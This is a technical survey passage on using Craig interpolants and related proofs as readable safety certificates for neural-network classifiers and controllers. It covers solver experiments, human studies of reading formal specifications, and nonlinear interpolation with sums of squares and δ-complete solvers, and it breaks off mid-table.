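Kolárik and colleagues tested the methods on the heart-attack and obesity data and on three image collections: MNIST, CIFAR10 (everyday objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They trained networks with one to eight hidden layers of 50 neurons each for the medical data, and one to fourteen for the images, then computed explanations for 100 samples from each data set. Each explanation had a time limit of 5 minutes for the medical data, 10 for MNIST and CIFAR10, and 15 for GTSRB.

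With the ordinary encoding, the solver never finished on a network with more than four hidden layers. Guidance alone did considerably better, although it leaves the whole network in the formula. Fixing every phase was fastest on the medical data and on GTSRB but had time-outs on deeper MNIST and CIFAR10 networks. The team attributes the time-outs to OpenSMT's simplex procedure, which came close to its worst case on these heavily constrained problems. The hybrid was usually the best or second-best method.

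VeriX was much slower on the images but slightly faster than all of these methods on the heart-attack data. Networks with 200 neurons per layer were much harder, and only some of the methods finished at every depth. VeriX is also no longer the strongest method for comparison. Kolárik and colleagues could not run its successor, VeriX+, on their full set of tests. Boumazouza et al. (2026), in *FAME*, report smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+ on medium to large networks. Their explanations still select individual inputs, so they do not express relations between inputs as an interpolant can.

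One might expect fixed phases to give narrower explanations. The team checked this on heart-attack networks with one to four hidden layers, using the "strong" variant:

- 98 per cent of the explanations from the ordinary encoding and from guidance were equivalent.
- With all phases fixed, the explanation covered everything that the guided one did in 100 per cent of cases. For the hybrid the figure was 95 per cent.
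- Fixing all phases also covered everything the hybrid did in 98 per cent of cases.

Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the region where neurons keep the phases they have on the sample is still large, and that interpolation generalises more easily inside it because the constraints there are simpler. The three-input example fits this explanation. But "strong" interpolants stay fairly close to the sample, and with weaker variants the regions often overlapped without either containing the other. Nobody has made the comparison for deeper networks, where the region could be much smaller because hundreds of neurons must all keep their phases.

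The formulas can also take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, depending on the network and the input, while a VeriX explanation takes up a few kilobytes. A single inequality over a CIFAR10 image can involve all 3,072 input values. Nobody can read a formula this large directly, but a program can still evaluate it on a given input or search it for particular points.

### Treating layers as steps

Kolárik and colleagues also tried a different kind of certificate. They treated the network as a system that moves from one state to the next, where a state consists of the neuron values in one layer. They then searched for an inductive invariant, which here means a condition that

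1. holds for the sample at the input layer,
2. carries over from each layer to the next,
3. guarantees the class at the output layer.

A program searches by filling in templates, such as upper and lower bounds on one neuron's value, and keeping the candidates that pass the checks. This gives the user more control over the form of the result than interpolation would, and each check involves only one layer.

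This work was a proof of concept. On the medical networks, the search mostly timed out with the ordinary encoding but was much faster with fixed phases. On the image networks, it timed out every time. The choice of templates matters a great deal, because bounds on single neurons miss relations such as h1 ≥ 4h2.

### Interpolants inside the search

Other researchers have used interpolants to speed up verification instead of showing them to a user. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) studies networks in which every hidden neuron outputs −1 or 1, so a SAT solver can handle them without arithmetic. The method cuts the network after its first block of layers. One solver call finds a slightly altered image and the hidden values it produces. A second call checks whether those values can lead to a wrong label. If they cannot, the solver finds a subset of the values that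 rules out a wrong label by itself. This subset is an interpolant, and the method excludes every image that produces it before trying again.

These interpolants closely resemble the layer properties that Gopinath and colleagues later extracted from data. If the search ends without finding a misclassified image, every permitted image produces at least one of the excluded patterns. Joining the patterns with "or" then gives an interpolant for the whole set of permitted images, which is the kind of statement a safety certificate needs. The 2017 paper uses the patterns only to guide the search, so it does not indicate how long the combined formula would be.

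The networks had four internal blocks, one with 200 neurons and three with 100. The experiments used 200 images from each of three versions of MNIST, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. When each pixel could change by one grey level, the interpolant-based search solved 197 of the rotated digits in an average of 13.5 seconds, while a plain SAT solver solved 179 in an average of 57.4 seconds. The interpolant-based search was also faster on the ordinary digits, but it solved 171 to the plain solver's 180. For 138 of the 200 digits on a photographic background, it proved that no permitted change could fool the network. That number fell to 21 when pixels could change by three levels, and to 4 when they could change by five.

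*PICID* (2025) extends the verifier Marabou with a related idea. Whenever Marabou rules out part of the search, *PICID* analyses the proof and finds a small set of neuron phases that is enough to cause the contradiction. The solver then avoids that combination in the rest of the search. Like an interpolant, the resulting clause summarises a proof and omits details unnecessary to it, but the clause excludes combinations of phases, whereas an interpolant describes the inputs or a chosen layer.

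### From single inputs to operating regions

The Lugano trials avoid much of the difficulty of verifying a region. When A fixes every input, it also determines the phase of every neuron, so the solver is confirming a calculation that could be done by running the network. Labbaf and colleagues acknowledge that this is why the interpolants are quick to compute. For a region, the solver has to rule out every combination of phases that occurs inside it, as in Marabou's long proofs for ACAS Xu.

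One experiment gives a rough idea of how much computing time interpolation adds. For the heart-attack network, Labbaf and colleagues used interval explanations, which are small regions, as A in place of the samples. The interpolants covered strictly more than the intervals, as expected, but the average time rose from 0.04 to 2.53 seconds. That is still quick, but this network has only 50 hidden neurons, and another method had already proved the regions safe.

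Collecting many samples is not enough to certify an operating region either. That would require showing that the explanations together cover the whole region, including the parts far from any sample, and none of these trials attempted it. The Lugano papers also do not report passing a refutation to an independent checker, so a user has to trust OpenSMT or verify each formula again.

The networks are small by the standards of current verifiers. Labbaf and colleagues' digit network has about 159,000 weights and constants, and the largest of Kolárik and colleagues' 50-neuron networks have fewer than 190,000. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and one, VGGNet16, with 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the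 main track, 1,982 by proving the property and 1,182 by finding a counterexample. This total does not show how it did on the 18 questions about VGGNet16. Many of the competition's questions cover only small changes to a single image, so they do not cover a whole operating region either.

Network size may matter less for controllers. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters. Another of the competition's benchmarks, cersyve, tests whether a property holds for every state of a controlled system within given bounds. Its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The Lugano tools already handle larger networks than these when A is a single sample. An obvious next experiment would be to compute interpolants for such a controller with the whole operating region in A.

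Certificates are still needed with the large verifiers. The competition's best-performing tools calculate linear bounds on a graphics processor and split the problem where the bounds are too loose, but the rules do not require them to produce a proof. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "no solution" answers as a longer-term goal.

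## Can people read and audit the result?

In the Lugano trials, the explanation of a single handwritten digit could contain more than 67,000 inequalities. Length is only one obstacle for a reader, though. "Readable" can mean that a formula is short, that it uses terms the reader already understands, or that it contains enough information for the reader to notice a wrong specification.

A short formula does not always use familiar quantities. In the three-input network, h1 ≥ 4h2 is very short, but it describes two neurons that nobody chose for their meaning. After exhaustive reduction, an explanation for the heart-attack network has about four inequalities on average, yet one inequality may combine age, cholesterol and other measurements in a weighted sum that doctors have no use for. The toy controller's y ≤ 1 is both short and familiar, but it does not show whether 2 was the right limit.

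### How short can an interpolant be?

An interpolant written as a circuit, meaning a formula in which repeated parts are shared, is at most about as large as the refutation it comes from. A proof system has feasible interpolation if every refutation yields an interpolant circuit at most polynomially larger than the refutation.

This limit does not help a reader much, because refutations for trained networks can have many thousands of steps.

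Even a method that ignores the refutation probably cannot always find a small interpolant. Suppose A is the claim that one list is the prime factorisation of a whole number N and contains a prime below a threshold k. B is the claim that another list is the prime factorisation of N and contains no prime below k. They conflict because N has only one prime factorisation. A and B share only the variables for N and k, so an interpolant can mention only those, and it must be true exactly when N has a prime factor below k. Anyone who could evaluate it quickly could find a factor of N by varying k. If such interpolants were always small, small circuits could factor large numbers, and much of today's cryptography depends on the assumption that they cannot. In the 1980s, the logician Daniele Mundici connected the size of interpolants with open questions about computation.

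If every interpolant for a problem is large, a proof system with feasible interpolation has no short refutation of it. *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation* (2025) gives a standard example. A states that a graph has a large group of points that are all connected to each other, and B states that the graph can be coloured with fewer colours than such a group needs. In proof systems whose interpolants for this example can avoid "not", every proof has size at least 2 to a power that grows almost as fast as the cube root of n. This bound applies to resolution and does not depend on any unproven assumption.

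Logicians designed these formulas to be hard, and trained networks may be much easier. But even a short interpolant may not be useful. If the cut is at the inputs, the list of a patient's own 13 measurements is an interpolant, but it doesn't guarantee the class for any other patient.

### Searching for a simple formula

The usual algorithms do not look for short interpolants. In Monniaux's example, two solvers returned "x ≤ 1 or y ≤ 1", although a single inequality was enough. To look for one of the form ax + by ≤ c, we can treat a, b and c as unknowns, with a and b non-negative. The inequality must hold at the outer corners of A's two halves, (1, 4) and (4, 1), and fail at B's lowest corner, (3, 3):

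- a + 4b ≤ c, from the first half of A
- 4a + b ≤ c, from the second half of A
- 3a + 3b > c, from B

One solution is a = b = 1 and c = 5, which gives x + y ≤ 5. The conditions on the unknowns are linear, so the simplex method can solve them.

Albarghouthi and McMillan developed this idea in *Beautiful Interpolants* (2013). Their method takes a few cases from A and B and looks for a simple formula that separates them. If the formula isn't an interpolant for the whole problem, the method adds a case on which the formula fails and tries again. They reason that a simple fact that covers several cases is likely to cover many of the others too.

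When A contains a single input and B contains the network, each case is a combination of phases in which the network chooses another class. One inequality that excludes several cases could replace several inequalities from the proof. In the three-input network, 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0 alone excludes every input of class 2. One inequality is not always enough, because it cannot exclude two regions if the sample lies directly between them. The Lugano trials compared only variants of the Farkas interpolant, so they do not show how much searching for simpler interpolants would shorten the formulas.

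### A segment, a point and a volume

Another approach leaves the formula unchanged and summarises the region it describes. In *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) call the Lugano tool's output "machine-level complex and unreadable". They propose three summaries and try them on heart-attack and digit classifiers like those in the earlier trials.

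The first summary is the longest straight segment inside the region. A program picks random pairs of points on the region's surface and keeps the pair that is furthest apart. The regions are convex, so the whole segment lies inside, and the network gives every point on it the same class. For one patient, with all measurements rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the segment is

0.3 ≤ age ≤ 1, and cholesterol = −0.096 × age + 0.24.

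The line segment is much easier to read than the original formula, and it keeps the guarantee even if the random search missed a longer one. But the guarantee now covers only that segment, in a two-dimensional slice where the patient's other measurements are fixed. The ends of the segment lie on the edge of the region, so rounding the coefficients can move them outside, and the rounded formula needs its own check.

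The relation can also be misleading. The explanation x1 + x3 ≥ 4 does not mention x2, but in the full input cube, x2 rises with x3 along one of the region's longest segments, from (4, 0, 0) to (0, 4, 4). Along another segment of the same length, from (4, 4, 0) to (0, 0, 4), x2 falls as x3 rises. Neither relation has anything to do with the class. Leopardi and colleagues guard against a different problem, which is that the longest direction of a nearly round region is arbitrary. Using their test, they found that four of the illustrated regions were nearly round.

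For images, the explanation's region can be shown as a picture of its minimum-norm point, the point closest to zero. Zero is black in the digit images, so this is roughly the darkest image for which the explanation still guarantees the digit. The "strong" variant gives a dense pattern of bright pixels, while the "weak" variant, whose formula covers more images, gives a sparse, fuzzy one that is harder to recognise.

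The minimum-norm point also keeps the guarantee, although for one image we could get the same information by running the network. Leopardi and colleagues use the point to identify the pixels that must be brighter than zero for the classification, but a pixel that is positive at this point is not always required to be. For x1 + x3 ≥ 4, the minimum-norm point is (2, 0, 2), but x3 need not be positive, because (4, 0, 0) satisfies the same formula.

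The third summary estimates the region's volume by drawing random points from the input space and counting how many satisfy the formula. The table gives the averages for the heart-attack network.

| Variant | Share of the whole input space | Share of a two-input slice |
|---|---|---|
| Farkas ("strong") | 0.00077% | 0% |
| Flexible Farkas ("mid") | 0.034% | 34% |
| Dual Farkas ("weak") | 0.35% | 49% |

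In the earlier trials, the "weak" variant freed 100 per cent of the inputs from their fixed values, but on average it covers about one three-hundredth of the input space. The share of real patients it covers may differ, because patients are not spread evenly over all combinations of measurements.

The volume is only an estimate, unlike the segment and the point. For the "mid" formulas, the average error was 15 per cent with 100,000 random points and 1 per cent with ten million, which took about 97 seconds. Leopardi and colleagues intend all three summaries for experts such as physicians, who need not know logic, but report no study in which such experts used them.

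### How well people read formal specifications

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults on a related task, checking specifications (sets of rules) for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen during given periods of time. Each participant judged 30 cases, each with a starting map and a specification of only 17 to 49 symbols, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. They could answer that it was valid, that no plan could obey it, or that some plan could obey it and still lose.

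Participants averaged 45 per cent accuracy. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants were biased towards that answer. When a specification allowed the robot to lose, they were wrong more often than right, and this is the most dangerous mistake in a safety review.

Translating the symbols into English or drawing a decision tree did not significantly affect accuracy, although participants preferred the English. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed their temporal-logic formulas were interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

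Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* by making people work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game, this time answering only "valid" or "invalid". Two groups had to draw paths for the robot before they answered, either three winning paths for "valid" or one losing path for "invalid". The software showed one of these groups whether each path obeyed the specification.

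| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The scores were higher than in the earlier experiment, but guessing between two answers would give 50 per cent on average. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing examples may have focused attention on a few possible paths, when the question was about all of them.

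These experiments are only indirect evidence about interpolants. A rule about timing may be harder to understand than a bound on two measurements, and most participants were not experts on the system they were checking. But judging an interpolant requires a similar skill, because it also describes a whole set of cases at once. The experiments give no reason to assume that people will judge an interpolant correctly just because it is short or has been translated into English.

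People may do better with individual cases. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study in which participants decided whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants were more accurate, though they also had training in logic and only two answers to choose from. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses this kind of judgement to find the right specification. The user labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it.

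An interpolant could supply examples for such a review. For x1 + x3 ≥ 4, a program could show the engineer inputs from the edge of the region, such as (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 4), and the engineer could judge whether class 1 is the right answer there. Hurley and colleagues similarly recommend generating edge cases automatically and showing them to the reviewer.

### What a robustness proof relies on

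Some researchers start from the proof and extract the parts that matter most. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2023) studies proofs that small changes to an image's pixels cannot change the class the network assigns to it. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, the verifier computes an interval, called a proof feature, that contains the neuron's value for every permitted version of the image.

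A network can have hundreds of proof features, so the method, SuPFEx, removes as many as it can. It ranks neurons by the most each could contribute to the difference between the class scores, sets the outgoing weights of the lower-ranked half to zero, and runs the verifier again. If the property still holds, SuPFEx discards those neurons. If not, it keeps the higher-ranked half and continues with the lower-ranked half. On one digit classifier with 1,000 neurons in the last hidden layer, this left an average of 5.57 features per proof.

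Banerjee and colleagues then made pictures of the pixels that the most important feature responds to. In networks with ordinary training, these pixels included parts of the background. Networks trained on adversarial examples relied less on the background, while networks trained specifically for provable robustness also ignored parts of the object. A verifier can therefore prove the same robustness property for two networks that satisfy it for different reasons, one of which an engineer might not trust. The pictures carry no guarantee, because they average the network's sensitivity over 100 random images, and the researchers judged by eye which pixels were meaningful.

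The short list of features isn't a certificate for the original network either. For example, in the region x1 + x3 ≥ 4 of the three-input network, h1 lies between 4 and 12 and h2 is always 0. SuPFEx would rank h2 lowest because a value of 0 adds nothing to the scores. With h2 removed, h1 ≥ 4 is enough to guarantee class 1, but in the original network the input (2, 4, 0) also has h1 = 4 and gets class 2. The original network outputs class 1 throughout the region because h2 is inactive there. An interpolant for that network would have to include this fact, which SuPFEx would discard.

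### Short proofs as a test of understanding

A person who understands how a network works should be able to prove things about it with less calculation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each received four numbers between 0 and 63 and had to return the largest. By studying the weights, the team found that the models attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to.

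Running such a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is. The team used its understanding of the model to replace this with shorter calculations that each prove a lower bound on the accuracy.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
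| Use the full explanation of the model | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model but gave weaker bounds. The explanation describes each part of the model only approximately, so the proof must allow for the remaining errors combining in the worst possible way. This would be a serious problem for a safety certificate, since a model with a proven accuracy of 95.31 per cent could still fail on nearly one input in twenty.

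Later work supports the link between understanding and proof length. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares rival explanations of the same kind of network by turning them into proofs, and the better explanation gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) likewise measures how well someone understands part of a network by how little computation they need to check its behaviour on all inputs.

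The main obstacle is that people have had to write these proofs by hand for each model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activity in several layers of a model into a common set of features. So far, the errors are too large to prove anything useful about a whole model, even a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories.

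A faster proof doesn't always mean a person has understood anything. Gopinath and colleagues' pattern of 48 neurons sped up a proof for ACAS Xu, but a reader can learn very little from the pattern.

### Certificates in plain English

A language model could also explain a certificate in words, as long as the explanation is accurate. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) tests accuracy by translating in both directions. One small neural network turns the certificate into English, and a second reconstructs the certificate from the English alone. An ordinary program then compares the reconstruction with the original. If the explanation names the wrong state or puts it in the wrong place, the two certificates should differ.

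The test covered 420 certificates about financial procedures, including inductive invariants and counterexamples. The system tried up to 37 ways of generating each explanation and used the comparison program to help choose one. With this selection, 90.0 per cent of the explanations led back to a certificate with no incorrect facts. Without it, the best single setting reached 61.7 per cent. The best pairing of four general-purpose models, all since superseded, reached 76.1 per cent. When the test used sentence patterns missing from the training data, the system's score fell to 82.4 per cent.

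Of the 42 explanations that failed, 33 contained only one incorrect fact. Some of the 42 were probably accurate but misread by the second network, which misread 3.6 per cent of the reference texts. One error may be tolerable in a general summary, but in an interpolant a single wrong sign, or "at least" in place of "at most", can turn a correct guarantee into a false one. The comparison still shows which explanations failed, so a system could withhold them and show the formal certificate instead.

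Rodriguez and colleagues did not run a formal study with readers, but the people responsible for the procedures said the texts were understandable. The certificates also listed named states such as "SanctionsScreening", which are close to English. An ordinary program can translate a formula such as 2x1 + x3 ≥ 7 into words without error, but "twice the first input plus the third is at least seven" is no easier to understand than the formula.

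### Is it enough to read the specification?

*Provably safe systems* argues that people need to understand only the specification and the checker. If so, most of these difficulties stop mattering. The argument is right when the only question is whether the property holds, because a checker can confirm an interpolant with 67,000 terms as reliably as one with two, without anyone reading it.

But relying on the specification alone makes safety depend on a task that people performed badly in the experiments. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements rather than errors in implementing them. If reviewers tend to approve a faulty specification, even a flawless checker will only confirm that the network satisfies that faulty specification. Showing the same reviewers a second formula may not help,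 because they may approve that one too.

An interpolant is most useful when it contradicts what the reader expects. Suppose a specification requires a car's controller to brake whenever an obstacle is within 20 metres. The solver proves that the controller does this and returns the interpolant "distance ≤ 60", with no condition on speed. The interpolant shows that the car also brakes at walking pace for an obstacle 60 metres away. An engineer would probably see that the specification needs a second requirement, against unnecessary braking. The original specification and the checker's verdict would not have shown this.

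An engineer can usefully audit an interpolant only if its inputs are familiar quantities and few enough to think about together. The interpolant must also cover more than the original region, because the strongest variant may simply return that region, such as "distance ≤ 20". These conditions are realistic for a controller with two to six inputs. For an image classifier, the formula is a set of weighted sums over hundreds of pixels. Nobody has expectations about such sums, so a reader learns little from the formula beyond the checker's result.

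## What happens when the background theory is not linear arithmetic?

Linear arithmetic is enough for ReLU networks, but many learned components need more. Controllers often use tanh or sigmoid neurons, which follow smooth curves. The transformers behind language models multiply intermediate results together and apply softmax in the middle of the network, where it cannot be left out of the encoding. A requirement such as "stay at least 500 metres away" involves squares, even if the network is piecewise linear. Computers also run networks with rounded numbers rather than exact ones.

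### What a theory has to provide

Most of the extraction procedure carries over unchanged, because Cimatti and colleagues confined the arithmetic to the rule for theory lemmas. A new theory needs a solver that can refute a list of constraints, and a way to compute an interpolant for each list the solver refutes. That interpolant should contain no quantifiers ("for all" or "there is").

Finding an interpolant would be trivial if we allowed quantifiers. Let A be x² + y² ≤ 1, and suppose B contains x but not y. The formula "there is a y such that x² + y² ≤ 1" follows from A, contradicts B and depends only on x. But it just restates A, and checking whether it holds for a particular x requires solving for y. The equivalent formula −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is more useful because we can check it directly. Replacing a quantified formula with an equivalent one that has no quantifiers is called quantifier elimination.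 Used this way, it always gives the strongest interpolant, because the result contains everything A implies about the shared variables.

Some theories do not allow this step. Over the integers, let A be y = 2a and B be y = 2b + 1. The only interpolant is "y is even", and no quantifier-free formula built from +, ≤ and whole numbers can express that. The language needs an extra symbol for divisibility or integer division, which is why Rümmer's rules for integers use one.

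### Polynomials

Polynomial arithmetic over the real numbers is decidable, meaning an algorithm can settle every question in it after finitely many steps. It also allows quantifier elimination, so a quantifier-free interpolant always exists. However, the standard elimination algorithm can take doubly exponential time in the number of variables, so it cannot eliminate hundreds of hidden neurons.

A cheaper method extends the idea of Farkas coefficients. Dai, Xia and Zhan (2013), in *Generating Non-Linear Interpolants by Semidefinite Programming*, introduced a version for formulas A and B with exactly the same variables. Gan, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation*, removed that restriction. In place of non-negative numbers, the multipliers are sums of squares, which are polynomials that can never be negative. If A consists of constraints f1 ≥ 0, …, fm ≥ 0 and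 B of constraints g1 ≥ 0, …, gn ≥ 0, we look for a polynomial h in the shared variables such that

h − 1 = u0 + u1·f1 + … + um·fm

−h − 1 = v0 + v1·g1 + … + vn·gn

where every u and v is a sum of squares. Whenever A holds, the right-hand side of the first equation is at least 0, so h ≥ 1. Whenever B holds, the second equation gives h ≤ −1. The formula h > 0 is therefore an interpolant.

For example, let A be 1 − x² − y² ≥ 0 and B be x − 2 − z² ≥ 0. The polynomial h = 3 − 2x works because

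2 − 2x = (x − 1)² + y² + 1·(1 − x² − y²)

2x − 4 = 2z² + 2·(x − 2 − z²).

The interpolant is x < 3/2. A program checks it by multiplying out both equations and comparing the coefficients, which is nearly as simple as checking Farkas coefficients.

Gan and colleagues prove that such an h exists whenever A and B conflict and all their variables are bounded. A single polynomial is enough even if A and B each allow several separate regions of the shared variables. In principle, one polynomial inequality could therefore replace the thousands of linear inequalities in an interpolant for a ReLU network. But the required degree isn't known in advance, so the user has to guess one and raise it if the search fails.

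The resulting formulas can be very hard to read. One of Gan and colleagues' examples has only two shared variables, but its interpolant has degree 10 and 66 terms, with coefficients such as 85.868928829. Another has three shared variables and four local variables on each side, but its interpolant has only seven terms. A polynomial over the heart-attack classifier's 13 inputs can have 105 terms at degree 2 and 2,380 at degree 4.

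The search uses semidefinite programming, a kind of numerical optimisation, so rounding usually leaves the two sides of each equation slightly different. Gan and colleagues therefore add a step that verifies the result, and for the degree-10 example they confirmed the interpolant with a symbolic algebra program. The constant 1 in the equations also leaves room for error. If the two sides differ by less than 1 throughout the bounded region, h is still positive wherever A holds and negative wherever B holds.

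The solver Yices2 needs no sums of squares. Niemetz and Preiner, in *Bit-Precise Interpolation in Bitwuzla*, describe its results as explanations of why values that B allows for the shared variables cannot be extended to a solution of A. In the example above, B allows x = 2, but no y satisfies 4 + y² ≤ 1. The solver generalises this failure to a condition such as x ≤ 1, which follows from A and excludes x = 2. If B still allowed other values, the solver would repeat the step and join the conditions with "and". The bounds in these conditions can be irrational, as in "x is below the largest root of x³ − 3x + 1". Such a bound is exact, but readers have to compute its approximate value, here 1.53.

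### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax

Sigmoid, σ(z) = e^z / (e^z + 1), uses the exponential function, as do tanh and softmax. In the 1950s, the logician Alfred Tarski asked whether real arithmetic remains decidable when the exponential function is added. The question was still open when Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved, in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, that it is equivalent to asking whether an algorithm can always verify networks made of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU neurons. An NLReLU neuron outputs ln(max(z, 0) + 1).

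One half of the proof is straightforward. The equation y = σ(z) can be rewritten as (e^z + 1)·y = e^z, so an algorithm for arithmetic with exponentials could verify the networks. The other half is more surprising because a network with fixed weights cannot multiply two variables directly. But for every x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x,

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. The three smooth kinds of neuron can therefore express logarithms together, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A verifier that always gave the right answer for these networks could thus be used to solve Tarski's problem.

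This half of the proof needs NLReLU, which few networks use, and Isac and colleagues left networks without NLReLU to future work. *Verisig* (2018) shows that sigmoid networks are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is true. It also proves decidability without the conjecture for networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights.

Even a positive answer to Tarski's question would not guarantee quantifier-free interpolants. Let A be y > 0, w·y = x and z = y·e^w, and let B be y > 0, v·y = x and z ≠ y·e^v. The shared variables are x, y and z. For positive y, any interpolant must be equivalent to z = y·e^(x/y). Logicians have long known that addition, multiplication and the exponential function cannot express this condition without a quantifier. Adding a division symbol solves this particular case.

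### Answers up to a tolerance

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoid the open question by allowing a small error δ, such as 0.001. Their procedures give one of two answers:

- "unsatisfiable", which means that the original formula has no solution,
- "δ-satisfiable", which means that the formula has a solution if we relax its constraints by up to δ, so that t ≥ 0 becomes t ≥ −δ.

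δ-complete procedures suit safety proofs because their "unsatisfiable" answer involves no approximation. The other answer may indicate a real counterexample or a near miss. Gao and colleagues prove that such procedures exist for a wide range of functions, including exponentials, when the variables are bounded. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) extends the result to formulas with quantifiers over bounded ranges. The tolerance also makes the problem easier. According to Isac and colleagues, finding the range of a sigmoid network's output up to a given error is NP-complete, like exact verification of ReLU networks.

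The solver dReal is based on this idea. Zufferey (2016), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal*, explains that dReal starts from a box containing all the permitted values. It uses interval arithmetic to discard parts of the box where some constraint cannot hold, and it splits the box in two when it can't discard any more. The calculation allows for the solver's rounding errors. A positive δ guarantees that the search ends, because the solver can stop splitting once a box is small enough.

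Consider a controller with two inputs between 0 and 2 and the output u = 2·tanh(0.5x1 + 0.25x2). It operates in the region where both inputs are at most 1, and any output above 1.6 is unsafe. Put the operating region in A, and put the input limits, the controller and u > 1.6 in B. If the solver splits the box at x1 = 1, it needs no further splits:

- For x1 ≤ 1, the output is at most 2·tanh(1), or about 1.52, so B cannot hold. The partial interpolant is "true".
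- For x1 > 1, A cannot hold. The partial interpolant is "false".

Since x1 is a shared variable, the interpolant is "(x1 ≤ 1 and true) or (x1 > 1 and false)", which simplifies to x1 ≤ 1. This covers twice the operating region. If the split is on a variable that A and B do not share, the two partial interpolants combine as in a resolution step. Gao and Zufferey extract interpolants from dReal's proofs, and Gan and colleagues describe the results as combinations of linear constraints. Each constraint is simple, but a solver may need many of them to follow a slanted or curved boundary with boxes.

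If the solver answers "δ-satisfiable", it produces no interpolant. In Gan and colleagues' degree-10 example, A and B conflict, but dReal 3 still gave this answer with δ = 0.001, and dReal 4 had produced no answer after 20 hours. The same could happen with the tanh controller if its operating region extended to x1 + 0.5x2 ≤ 2.197. Its highest output would then be about 1.59992, which is safe by less than 0.0001. An engineer would probably not want to certify a controller with such a small margin anyway.

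A proof of this kind is harder to check than a list of Farkas coefficients because the checker needs reliable bounds on tanh for every box. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (2014) presents a way to turn the solver's steps, including those that involve functions like tanh, into complete formal proofs.

### Interpolants from a simpler problem

A linear solver can still handle tanh if we first replace A and B with simpler formulas. Suppose that A implies A′, that B implies B′, and that I is an interpolant for A′ and B′ containing only variables shared by A and B. Then I is also an interpolant for A and B:

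1. A implies A′ and A′ implies I, so A implies I.
2. Any solution of I and B would also be a solution of I and B′, which have none in common.
3. I contains only variables shared by A and B, by assumption.

The assumption about variables matters because an approximation may introduce new ones, such as an error term that occurs in both A′ and B′. Kolárik and colleagues used ReLU networks, but they state that their method also works for smooth activation functions, relying on this kind of over-approximation.

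For the tanh controller, let z = 0.5x1 + 0.25x2. When z ≥ 0, tanh z ≤ z, because the two are equal at 0 and the slope of tanh is never more than 1. In B, we can therefore replace u = 2·tanh(z) with u ≤ 2z, which gives

1.6 < u ≤ x1 + 0.5x2.

A contains the bounds x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1. Adding the first to half the second gives the Farkas interpolant, x1 + 0.5x2 ≤ 1.5. Its dual is x1 + 0.5x2 ≤ 1.6. Both are valid for the real controller.

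We can also calculate the exact safe set, because tanh is increasing and is the last step of this controller. The output is at most 1.6 exactly when tanh z ≤ 0.8, which means z ≤ ln 3. The exact condition is therefore x1 + 0.5x2 ≤ 2·ln 3, or about 2.197.

The dual interpolant misses much of this set. At (1.5, 1), for example, the controller's output is about 1.52, but the simplified problem allows any output up to 2. The point therefore satisfies B′ with u = 1.9, so no interpolant for A′ and B′ can include it.

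The approximation can also make the proof fail. Suppose we extend the operating region to x1 ≤ 1.2. The highest real output is then about 1.38, which is still safe. But the simplified problem has the solution x1 = 1.2, x2 = 1 and u = 1.7, so the solver reports a spurious counterexample.

A tighter linear bound recovers nearly all of the safe set. For z ≥ 0, tanh z ≤ 0.36z + 0.405, and this line almost touches the curve at z = ln 3, where the safe set ends. With this bound, the output can be unsafe only if 1.6 < 0.72z + 0.81, which gives the interpolant x1 + 0.5x2 ≤ 2.194. The table shows how much of the input domain each formula covers.

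| Formula | Share of the domain |
|---|---|
| Operating region | 25% |
| x1 ≤ 1, from splitting the box | 50% |
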